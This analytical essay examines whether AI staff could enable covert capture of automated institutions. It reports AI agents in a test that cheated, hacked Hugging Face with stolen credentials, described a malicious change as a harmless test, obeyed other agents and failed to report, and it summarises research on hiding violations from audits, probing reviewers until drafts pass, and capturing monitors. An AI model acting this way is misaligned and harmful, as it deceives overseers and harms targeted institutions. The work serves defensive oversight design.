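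The few agents that considered alerting people gave weak reasons for not doing it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a massive security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way to report. Some agents did raise the alarm, but on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority, much as if office staff reported a fraud to the people committing it.

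Most of the important agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. The target, Hugging Face, locked out the rest the next day, so the defence that worked was its own.

### When AI investigates AI

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The count of agents that considered alerting people comes from this kind of AI search, so it could be wrong.

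The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a harmless temporary test. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

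An AI auditor that reasoned this way about the vehicle contract might clear it because the AI buyers and the AI compliance officer had all signed. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but people could not have covered so much material in the time available.

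### Why copies make the same mistakes

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, and the rest ran on Sol, another OpenAI model. Agents often immediately understood each other's cryptic posts on the message board, perhaps because most of them were copies of the same model. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart.

They also made the same large mistake. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They got this idea from a published paper about the test. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around it, which led them to Hugging Face. Adding more copies did not correct the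 error, because they were all relying on the same paper.

An absence of reports is weaker evidence when the staff don't decide independently. If 700 people had independently decided whether to report an attack and none had, a statistician could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 230 such people would. But 700 agents that are mostly copies of one model, reading the same messages, are closer to a single case. The next model might behave quite differently, and if it did, most of its copies probably would too.

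The agents may have taken instructions from strangers partly because of their training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. One agent with no official authority sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

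Some agents also agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." Loyalty to colleagues also makes people slow to report them, but these agents had known each other for a few days at most.

### What an AI captor could expect

An AI captor in the ministry would benefit if the AI staff took its suggestions, kept working when they noticed something wrong, and told no one outside. The agents in July did all three without being threatened or bribed. They also ignored an explicit instruction to attack their targets only through one particular flaw.

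There are good reasons not to assume that AI clerks would do the same:

- The main model was built for research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.
- OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test. The investigators think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.
- Many of the agents had impossible tasks and a strong interest in cheating, whereas most invoices are easy to process honestly.
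- The agents had no supervisor to talk to and no obvious way to report anything.
- The transcripts cover only agents that found the message board. Tens of thousands of others were running, and some of them may never have tried to cheat.

A few days is also a short time to wait for a whistleblower, since people who know about a fraud often take months to report it. But only a handful of these agents considered making a report, so most were not hesitating over whether to do so.

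The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can fail together, though it gives little indication of how often they would. Of the differences listed above, the lack of a supervisor is the easiest for the ministry to address. It could give every AI clerk a simple way to contact a person outside the office, and remind it of this in each file. That might have helped the agent that wrote "No user", but perhaps not the one that thought reporting was someone else's job.

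The ministry could also avoid giving its AI staff reasons to cheat. If managers judged AI clerks by how many files they closed, and some files were impossible to close properly, the clerks would be in much the same position as the agents in the test. A captor could then offer them a shortcut, such as accepting any invoice with a signed job sheet, and the clerks might pass it on to each other.

### How far different suppliers would help

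The tests of unprompted reporting give some support for buying AI staff from several companies. Kimi and DeepSeek behaved very differently, as did the models in Rivasseau's test, so a ministry that mixed its suppliers would have a better chance of including a model that reports.

Suppose one model in three would always report a steered file and the others never would. A ministry with a single supplier has a 33% chance of choosing a model that reports. With three suppliers whose models differ independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

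The ministry gets this benefit only if every file passes through all three models. If one supplier's model handles vehicles, another's handles buildings and the third's handles software, each file passes through only one. The captor can then look for a model that stays silent and steer contracts into the category it handles. The chance that at least one of the three stays silent is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%, so an arrangement that looks more diverse could be easier to capture. It would be safer for one supplier's model to check invoices, another's to clear exceptions and the third's to audit the closed files.

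Using two models from the same company may add little protection. Sol made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but its agents joined the research model instead of exposing it. Models from different companies might also share some habits. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also reportedly set up improvised message boards without permission.

Contact between the models could also undo some of the benefit. An auditor that exchanges messages with AI buyers all day may start to treat their approval as permission, as Sol seems to have done after only reading about it. The ministry could have the auditor work from the original documents and keep it out of the buyers' discussions, but it would then miss anything suspicious the buyers said to each other.

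The ministry could also cause all its suppliers' models to fail together. A standard government contract might require every AI system to keep procurement files confidential, with no exception for reporting wrongdoing. If all three models obeyed, the chance of a report would fall from 70% to zero, however differently their developers had trained them. A captor would not have to influence any of the three companies, because the ministry's lawyers would probably have written that clause years earlier, for ordinary reasons.

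## Who controls the systems that monitor an automated institution

A ministry that doubts whether its AI staff would report a capture could have other software watch them. Continuous monitoring means automated checking of every transaction or action as it happens, in place of periodic samples. A monitor in the procurement office would read all 2,000 files a year, including the six steered ones that human auditors would mostly miss. But somebody has to run the monitor, and running it involves powers that a captor would want:

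- **Configuring it.** Someone who sets the rules can tell the monitor to ignore any amendment that raises a price by less than half. The amendment that added tyres to the vehicle contract raised it by a third.
- **Reading it.** Someone who receives the alerts first can tidy up a file before anyone else looks.
- **Pausing it.** A monitor that is down for maintenance on the day of an award will not check the award.
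- **Learning from it.** Someone who can see which drafts the monitor flags can keep revising until it flags none.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what happens when the party under scrutiny adapts to the scrutiny.

### Why more audits can mean better hiding

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model an AI agent that can follow the rules or break them, and that chooses how much effort to put into hiding any violation, for instance by rewriting its command history. The company that provides the agent audits its work at random. The agent understands the odds and the penalties, and does whatever scores best under its training objective.

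The provider writes the AI system's objective, so it can make the penalties as large as it likes. An employer cannot do this to a human clerk, who has limited savings and would turn down a job that came with ruinous fines. With large enough penalties, audits could in principle be rare.

This gets more complicated when an AI can hide what it does. Suppose an AI buyer gains 9 points by steering a contract, gains none by awarding it honestly, and loses 20 if an audit catches the steering. An audit always catches open steering, but the buyer can give up 2 points to hide it so that an audit catches it only one time in five.

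If the ministry audits 10% of files, open steering carries an expected penalty of 2 points and leaves a profit of 7. Hiding leaves only 6.6, so the buyer steers openly and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If the ministry triples its audits to 30%, open steering leaves a profit of 3 and hidden steering leaves 5.8, so the buyer starts hiding, and its chance of getting caught falls to 6%. The extra audits do deter some buyers, since one that stood to gain only 3 points would have steered before and is now honest. But the ministry catches a smaller share of the steering that remains, and could easily mistake this for good news. Gans and Holden add that hiding can also harm other people, so a violator under heavy scrutiny may do more damage than one under light scrutiny.

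A bigger penalty would deter the buyer. Hidden steering is worth 7 points to the buyer before penalties, and an audit catches a fifth of it, so the audit rate multiplied by the penalty must exceed 35. A penalty of 3,500 points would be enough if the ministry audited slightly more than 1% of files. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold: evidence survives the attempt to hide it, the agent cannot find out beforehand which work the provider will audit, and the penalty can exceed the reward at stake.

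Suppose instead that the 2 points bought complete erasure. Audits would then find nothing, so the buyer would keep its 7 points no matter how often the ministry audited or how large the penalty was. To deter the buyer, the ministry would have to make erasure more expensive or steering less rewarding.

Knowing about audits in advance is nearly as damaging. If the buyer could pay 1 point per file to learn whether the ministry would audit that file, it would steer only the unaudited ones, and the audits would find nothing. The buyer would gain from this unless the ministry audited at least 89% of files, and a larger penalty would make no difference. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out the schedule, even though they look like the cheapest form of protection.

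Gans and Holden apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face. On their message board, the agents mainly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Giving up earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, so cheating never scored worse than stopping. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing to lose. However, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the failures were that the penalty was too small and that OpenAI had fixed the scoring method in advance, which made the method worth investigating.

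One remedy is to reward AI agents for stopping when they can't complete a task. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling how training changes an agent's habits. In its model, once developers start penalising visible cheating, the agent learns to work honestly on tasks it can solve but to cheat covertly on tasks it can't. If the reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible is large enough, the agent learns to do that instead of cheating. The paper's check with a standard learning algorithm assumed that the agent knows which tasks are impossible, but an AI clerk with a muddled file may not know.

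Getting an agent to confess after a violation is harder. The penalty has to be high enough to deter violations, but an agent that has already committed one will confess only if doing so leaves it better off than continuing to hide it. Gans and Holden find that a single fine sometimes cannot achieve both deterrence and confession. A separate penalty for carrying on after the violation can achieve both if it is large enough and if carrying on without leaving evidence has a downside for the agent.

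### Whether penalties would deter an AI captor

The agent in this model pursues the objective its provider wrote. An AI captor has aims of its own, so a penalty in the training objective might not matter to it, except as a sign that people are about to retrain it or switch it off. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction need not change an agent's preferences.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes. The median gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. A single agent told to cause trouble is poor evidence about ordinary AI clerks, but it is a reasonable stand-in for someone trying to capture an institution.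 In another study in the paper, a human operator was responsible for the cheating, and no penalty on the agent would have affected that person.

A plainly stated rule may prevent more cheating by ordinary AI staff than the prospect of an audit. In the registered coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a threat of review deterred only one of the models from cheating, whereas a sentence stating the rule stopped all of them. But someone who captures the institution and edits the AI's instructions can leave that sentence out.

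The same tests give a reason not to rely on what AI staff write about their own work. In 22% of reports, the model described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. An AI clerk's note that it had "checked the invoice against current records" might be just as unreliable.

Records that an agent cannot erase are useful even when no penalty deters a captor, because the captor still leaves evidence in them that people can use to stop it.

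### How a captor could learn what passes

Gans and Holden's agent hides something that an auditor would recognise as a violation. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers a captor with less to hide, because everything it does has passed review. Peterson has in mind a new government that inherits its predecessor's AI systems. The model makes these assumptions:

- The law leaves a grey area between what it clearly allows and what it clearly forbids.
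- Reviewers cannot examine every borderline case by hand, so a government that uses AI widely has to turn the AI's uncertain judgments into a stable rule for what passes and what gets flagged.
- The government that builds the system acts in good faith, but its successor may not.
- The successor can submit a draft, see whether it passes, and revise it.

Peterson calls the boundary between the actions an AI reviewer passes and those it flags the "alignment surface". A new leader who wanted to turn a traditional regulator against opponents would have to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons for it. Some would refuse and others would leak. With an AI reviewer, the leader could revise the paperwork until it passed, then reuse that wording in thousands of cases.

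The chance that this works at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

Here ρ is the chance that one draft both passes and achieves something the captor wants, and ψ is the chance that the result lasts long enough to matter. M is the number of drafts the captor can try at each kind of decision, and N is the number of kinds. Suppose ρ is 1%, ψ is 50% and the ministry has five kinds of decision. A captor who can try 100 drafts at each has a 92% chance of at least one lasting success. If the ministry allows only five tries at each, the chance is 12%. If it allows 100 but courts and auditors reverse results quickly enough to cut ψ to 20%, the chance is 63%.

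The formula treats each attempt as independent. If one model reviewed all five kinds of decision, a trick that failed on vehicles would probably fail on buildings too. If every trick either worked on all five or failed on all five, the captor's chance of success would fall to 39%, but one success would work everywhere. Peterson thinks shared tools and training data could make wide use of AI more dangerous than the formula implies, because successful tricks could spread between agencies.

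Peterson finds that making review stricter and more uniform can eventually increase the danger. The figures below are invented to show how.

| How standardised the review is | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Partly | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Fully | 1% | 33% | 34% |

Early standardisation makes blatant abuse much easier to catch. Later rounds have little blatant abuse left to prevent, but they make the reviewer's behaviour more predictable and therefore easier to learn. The result depends on these diminishing returns and on standardisation not shrinking the grey area too quickly. Peterson accepts that the effect could disappear if clearer rules removed most of the ambiguity. Nobody has yet tested the model against data from real governments.

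In Peterson's model, letting overseers see more always reduces the risk, while making the boundary more predictable for insiders always raises it. Reforms usually do both. A ministry could instead give outside auditors every file and log while limiting how many drafts its own staff can submit and how much they learn from a rejection. Peterson also wants different people to test a policy and carry it out, and faster ways to reverse decisions. These protections take longer to build than the AI systems, so a government under pressure to cut costs may expand AI review before the protections are ready. Its successors may then find it too expensive to undo more than part of the expansion.

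An AI captor fits this model at least as well as a politician does. It could try more drafts without having to explain to a colleague why it wanted them. It might not even have to probe on purpose. If the ministry trained its planning system to produce files that win approval, the system would learn what passes just by doing its work, and it could use that knowledge for any aims it later turned out to have.

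A ministry could follow both papers, though they seem to conflict, by telling its AI staff the rules and the penalties but not which files it will audit or exactly which tests the auditor will apply. Gans and Holden's agent must understand the penalties before they can deter it, while Peterson wants insiders to learn less about the boundary.

### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that would make public tenders free of corruption. Opposition members banged their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

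In December 2025 the authorities took action against the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which had built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have also charged two owners of technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

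Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If so, the people running the alleged scheme feared a losing bidder enough to use violence against him. Software would be hard to threaten, but replacing officials with it would not protect outsiders like him.

As of August 2026, none of the accused had been indicted. The agency was still under investigation a month later, when ABC Color marked Diella's first year as a minister in *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

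Diella did not decide any of the tenders in the case, and as of August it had not yet begun its role in procurement. Rama had said that it would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Diella's own development was not among the tenders that prosecutors say were rigged. The case therefore gives no evidence that an AI would choose suppliers badly. If the charges are true, people in an office carried out the kind of corruption that Rama presented Diella as a way to cure. IntelliNews does not explain how prosecutors first learned of the scheme, so the case also does not show whether records or informants matter more.

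Officials at the agency that built Diella are accused of rigging tenders, which Diella is supposed to police. If Diella had already been scoring bids, the same officials might have been able to adjust the scoring. They could have changed the software once instead of arranging each tender separately, and the results would have carried the authority of a minister that supposedly cannot take bribes.

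### The people who read the alerts

Even when software does the monitoring, people usually decide what to do about its findings. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to watch a company. If people must check what the AI flags and there are too few of them, a partial investment in monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the ability to detect violations. If the company also has AI that makes it easier to redesign its conduct, the regulator needs even more monitoring to deter it.

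The reviewers also need to understand what they are reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework on an Australian government site, points out that every agent's actions can be logged clearly while no single log shows how the agents reached a decision. The clerk's log might record a valid invoice, the compliance officer's a valid exception and the buyer's a valid score. An auditor would have to combine all three to see who had been steering the contract. The framework also warns that monitoring what agents write can push them towards coded messages if the overseer's rules conflict with their goals.

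One solution is to have AI read the logs, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, but they depended on OpenAI for the capacity to do it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they repeatedly had to ask the company to raise the limit on how much text its models could process for them, from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. OpenAI agreed each time. A captured ministry that supplied its auditors' AI could refuse such requests by claiming that the system was busy.

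Another approach is to keep a person in charge and let AI assist. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much independence this preserves. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with help from an AI agent. Each made four decisions about the analysis and then recommended whether to extend or discontinue a policy. For each choice, a coin flip had secretly determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

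The participants chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half said the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and experts might resist a plainly wrong suggestion more often. But a careful captor would also steer people between reasonable options. The requirement for workshops near every depot is defensible, and so is the decision not to investigate it. If the captor could control which option the auditor's AI assistant favored, the auditor might clear the file in good faith and write a justification that shows no trace of the influence.

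Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment that uses borderline cases to test whether one AI system can make another audit it less independently just by explaining its own point of view. Even an auditor that resisted every such attempt would be of little use if the office it audited chose which files it saw, wrote its instructions and received its reports.

People can also undermine a monitor that works well by withholding its findings. The Veterans Affairs inspector general stopped publishing early alerts, and better detection would not have helped anyone who relied on them.

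### When a monitor becomes the thing to capture

A monitor concentrates protection that used to be spread across many people. In an earlier example, there was a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 people in the office would act against a capture. Suppose a monitor, together with whoever answers its alerts, would stop the same capture 95% of the time if the captor doesn't control the monitor, and never if the captor does. The ministry is better off with the monitor than with the 40 people only if the captor's chance of gaining control of it is below about 42%.

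If a ministry owns the monitor, its minister could almost certainly get past it by ordering a change to its settings and calling it a budget measure. An AI trying to capture the institution has no such authority, so the same monitor might work well against it. But automated offices will probably also use AI to maintain their software. If the system that updates the monitor is the AI attempting the capture, or runs on the same model, that AI may be better placed than the minister, because it doesn't need to give anyone a suspicious order.

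The ministry could keep some staff alongside the monitor. But the four people left in the earlier example would have only about an 8% chance of acting on their own, and they would be less likely to trust their doubts if the monitor kept reporting a clean office. Its reports might also make outsiders less watchful. During Robodebt, ministers answered critics for two years by citing an Ombudsman's conclusion that rested on false information, and a captured monitor could provide similar reassurance every day.

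Monitoring makes an institution harder to capture when someone outside it controls the monitor. An outside auditor would hold a copy of the records that nobody in the ministry could alter, including the monitor's settings and every change to them. The auditor would draw its sample only after the ministry had closed the files, so there would be no schedule to discover. The auditor and the ministry would receive alerts at the same time, including an automatic notice whenever somebody paused the monitor. The auditor would also treat any unexplained silence from the monitor as an alarm.

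Governments have built parts of this. Peterson cites rules and registers in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the EU that involve impact assessments, public lists of the algorithms in use, logging or review. These mostly help outsiders understand what a system does, and do less to settle who may change it. A register entry that was accurate when the monitor was installed will still look accurate after the captor has edited the monitor's rules.

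## Whether these jobs are automated before AI can capture institutions covertly

A ministry might need years to set up an outside auditor with its own copy of the records. Whether it has that long depends on when AI takes over the checking roles and when an AI first becomes able to capture an institution covertly. Either could happen first, or both could happen at about the same time.

### Three orders of events

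If AI can capture institutions covertly before these jobs are automated, the office still has its 40 people and the sceptics' argument is as strong as before. On the figures invented earlier, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 acts. But that chance falls to 33% once AI that never reports anything has replaced half the staff, and to 8% when only four people are left. The captor therefore has a good reason to wait until the staff are replaced, or to speed that up by helping the finance director write the business case for automating the invoice desk.

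If automation comes first, the ministry's AI staff can handle paperwork but could not plan and conceal a capture. The danger in those years comes from people, such as a minister who rewrites the AI clerks' instructions. The ministry also gains time to learn how AI staff fail while the failures are still easy to spot, and to place copies of the logs with an outside body. The scholars in Lawfare want governments to build such safeguards before they deploy AI at scale. But the extra time helps only if the ministry uses it. Officials whose office had run smoothly for five years might see no reason to pay for an outside auditor. The ministry would then have neither human staff nor new checks in place when it first faced an AI capable of capturing it.

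If AI becomes able to do these jobs and to capture institutions covertly at the same time, the first model good enough to replace a ministry's auditors will also be the first that could have misled them. The ministry will never have a period in which its AI staff are useful but can't covertly capture it, and it will have learned whatever it knows about supervising them from weaker models.

All three orders concern when capture becomes possible. A model that could capture a ministry might not be inclined to try, but the ministry would find that hard to confirm from outside, so it has to prepare for what the model could do.

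### Whether the same skills serve an auditor and a captor

One reason to expect AI to become able to do these jobs and to capture institutions covertly at about the same time is that both require many of the same skills. An auditor has to know the signs of a rigged tender, and therefore also knows which signs to avoid when rigging one. A compliance officer has to anticipate suppliers' excuses, which is most of what it takes to write a good one. Because companies train one general model and sell it for many jobs, a ministry probably couldn't buy a model that can detect wrongdoing but can't help conceal it.

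Some evidence for this comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it when it does something undesirable. In May 2026 AISI predicted that the properties that make this possible would erode, and by December its tests showed many of them weakening, some faster than it had expected. The finding matters for automated offices as well as laboratories because overseers now commonly use one advanced model to watch another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It does not show that any current model could capture a ministry, or that a model that is hard to monitor has something to hide.

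On the other side, AI abilities arrive unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Monitoring a process for problems seems to be easier for them than building something complicated. If ministries see the same pattern, AI could match invoices and monitor payments well before it could capture an institution, which is a long project involving many people and several sets of records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke in, but the company locked them out within a week.

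That would favour automation coming first. But the measurements come from one company and cover software work, and it isn't clear which kind of task deceiving an auditor resembles. Steering one contract may take only a convincing page about workshops near depots, and models already write convincing pages. Keeping control of a ministry for three years, while staff change and suppliers complain, looks much more like the complicated engineering tasks that the agents mostly failed.

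The pace of AI development also affects how long any gap would last. METR, the evaluator that investigated the July attack, found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own research work accounts for most of the acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agrees. If a ministry had expected four years between automating its audit desk and the arrival of AI that could capture it covertly, and the relevant abilities also improved twice as fast, it would have two years, while Parliament would still take as long as before to set up an outside audit body.

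### How far automation has gone

AI laboratories are furthest along in automation. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing summarised by the Chinese financial news outlet 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Claude also led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% or less early in the year, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it was close to a threshold beyond which progress would be drastically faster.

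OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a model.

These are mostly research and engineering jobs, not checking roles. They matter here because a captor that controlled how a laboratory trains its models could influence the AI clerks in every office that bought them, which is a wider reach than steering one ministry's contracts.

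Ordinary employers are well behind, with only a quarter of the organisations in ACFE's technology survey using AI or machine learning against fraud. If that share kept rising by 3.5 percentage points a year, as it has for the past two years, it would reach half in about seven years. The survey covers many kinds of employer, so it is only a rough guide to audit firms and banks' compliance departments, which have more money and more transactions to check than most.

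It is harder to tell how far along governments are in automating these jobs. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and designated 445 of them high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Only about half seem to have reached the pilot stage, judging by the Washington Examiner's count of 1,818. The number of uses is also a poor measure of how many jobs have been automated, because a tool that drafts emails and a system that decides benefit claims each count as one.

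| Institution | How much AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writes over 90% of code contributions and leads 26% of AI research and development | Supervise all the measured work |
| OpenAI | Finishes 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided | Set priorities, judge results, decide on deployment |
| Organisations in ACFE's survey | 25% use AI or machine learning against fraud | Send the tips that expose 43% of known frauds |
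| US federal agencies | 3,611 reported uses, 445 of them high-impact | Hold most checking roles |

The American figures also show that staff could go before AI is ready to replace them, a possibility the three orders leave out. Caputo points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce just as it starts to adopt AI. President Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs in 2025. A rule of February 2026 lets managers dismiss some career officials at will, and in June the Supreme Court let presidents remove agency heads whom Congress had tried to protect from dismissal. Officials are easier to frighten when they are easier to dismiss, so a captor could meet much less resistance from human staff than their headcount suggests.

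### What slow adoption changes

Scholars writing in Lawfare call government adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy" and expect government to lag the private sector for some time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that AI spreads only as fast as organisations can change how they work, and most slowly where errors are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

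The law also slows automation, because banks commonly have to name a person responsible for preventing money laundering, and a company's accounts generally need a qualified auditor's approval. These rules would be hard to change quickly. But they protect only the job of the person who signs, so a bank could automate nearly all the work of the 20 people who prepare what that person signs and still comply.

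If institutions automate slowly, people are more likely to still hold these jobs when AI first becomes able to capture institutions covertly. This delays the danger but does not necessarily make the eventual handover safer. A ministry that waits until 2032 to automate its audit desk will probably buy a 2032 model, which may be able to mislead it. The ministry will also have missed the years when AI staff were too limited to deceive anybody, whereas one that automated in 2026 would at least have had six years' practice with AI auditors.

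A purchasing rule that made the ministry approve a single version of a model and refuse automatic updates could help a little, because the ministry would know its AI auditor's limits. But the captor could still use newer models, and an auditor from 2028 might not detect a scheme planned by a system from 2032.

### When a few human reviewers remain

Before becoming fully automated, an office would probably spend years with AI staff doing the work and a few people approving it. Michael Livermore has warned that workers who only click "approve" have little real control. Part of the reason is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation, or may fail to look for a problem because the machine did not flag one. The second error is more useful to an AI trying to capture the institution, because a skillfully steered contract would not be flagged.

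Automation bias can be a reasonable response to experience. Someone who has checked 500 of an AI clerk's decisions and found them all correct has good reason to think that checking is a poor use of time. Niu argues that it is similarly rational for officials to rely on AI drafts, because approving a polished draft takes much less work than reconstructing the record behind it. Developers also train models partly on what human evaluators prefer, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers. Niu cites research showing that models often agree with a user's stated view even when the user is wrong. A reviewer who asks the AI clerk to confirm that a file looks fine may therefore get agreement even if the file has problems.

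In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the specialists usually followed their AI agent's lead, but they were choosing between defensible options, so the result measures the agent's influence more than the specialists' errors. Each specialist also made only a few decisions, far fewer than a reviewer in an automated office would make.

Suppose one person has to approve 600 invoices a day that AI clerks have already cleared, and two of them are false. An eight-hour day without breaks allows 48 seconds for each. That is enough time to read the supplier's name, the amount and the AI's one-line reason, but not to open the vehicle list and look for four cars. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.7% of the time and seem quick and accurate. A colleague who spends five minutes on each invoice will get through 96 and leave 504 in the queue.

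The slow colleague's method is better, if managers allow it. The colleague opens 96 invoices chosen at random and lets the rest through, which gives a 29% chance of opening at least one of the day's two false ones. Even someone who recognised only one in ten of the false invoices they opened would have about an even chance of catching one within 21 working days. Skimming all 600 would catch no false invoices of this kind, because the evidence is in a list the skimmer has no time to open. The captor must not be able to choose or predict the 96. Random sampling also works better against frequent false invoices than against six steered contracts a year.

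AI laboratories already face this problem on a larger scale. The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of the agents' work. At Anthropic, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, as 金融界 also reports. An engineer who had an hour to review a piece of code in 2024 would now have less than 80 seconds for the same amount.

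Anthropic's AI agents take too many actions for people to review them all by hand. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company says it screens every action before an agent carries it out. That came to more than a billion decisions in the month. At 48 seconds each, making those decisions by hand would have taken about 79,000 reviewers working every weekday.

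### Why override rates can mislead

An institution could look for automation bias by counting how often reviewers overrule the AI. A reviewer who never does is a bad sign, as Caputo suggests, but a low rate is hard to interpret. In the example with 600 invoices, a perfect reviewer would reject two, or 0.33%, but so would someone who rejected two at random. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a careful reviewer, a poor AI clerk, or a captor who wants honest invoices delayed.

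Anthropic's automated screening has the same problem. KSL reports that the screen blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 decisions in the month. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the agents behaved well almost all the time or the screen missed a good deal of misbehavior.

Test files would be more informative. The ministry could slip 50 false invoices into a month's work and count how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops four, the catch rate on the test files is 8%, whatever the override rate. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with fake weapons. The ministry would have to keep the AI clerks from learning which files were tests, because an AI that knew could help the reviewer with only those files. It would also have to vary the tests, because a reviewer who learns to spot duplicated invoice numbers may still miss a real fraud of another kind,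 such as an invoice for work that nobody did.

### Losing the people who know the job

An office that discovers that AI has captured it may want its human staff back, but by then few people may still know the job. The law professor Michael Karanicolas writes in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* that US agencies' early experiments with AI suffered from a lack of technical expertise. Now agencies are losing a generation of people who understand the subject. That makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is working, and managers who have spent heavily on one are reluctant to find out that it isn't.

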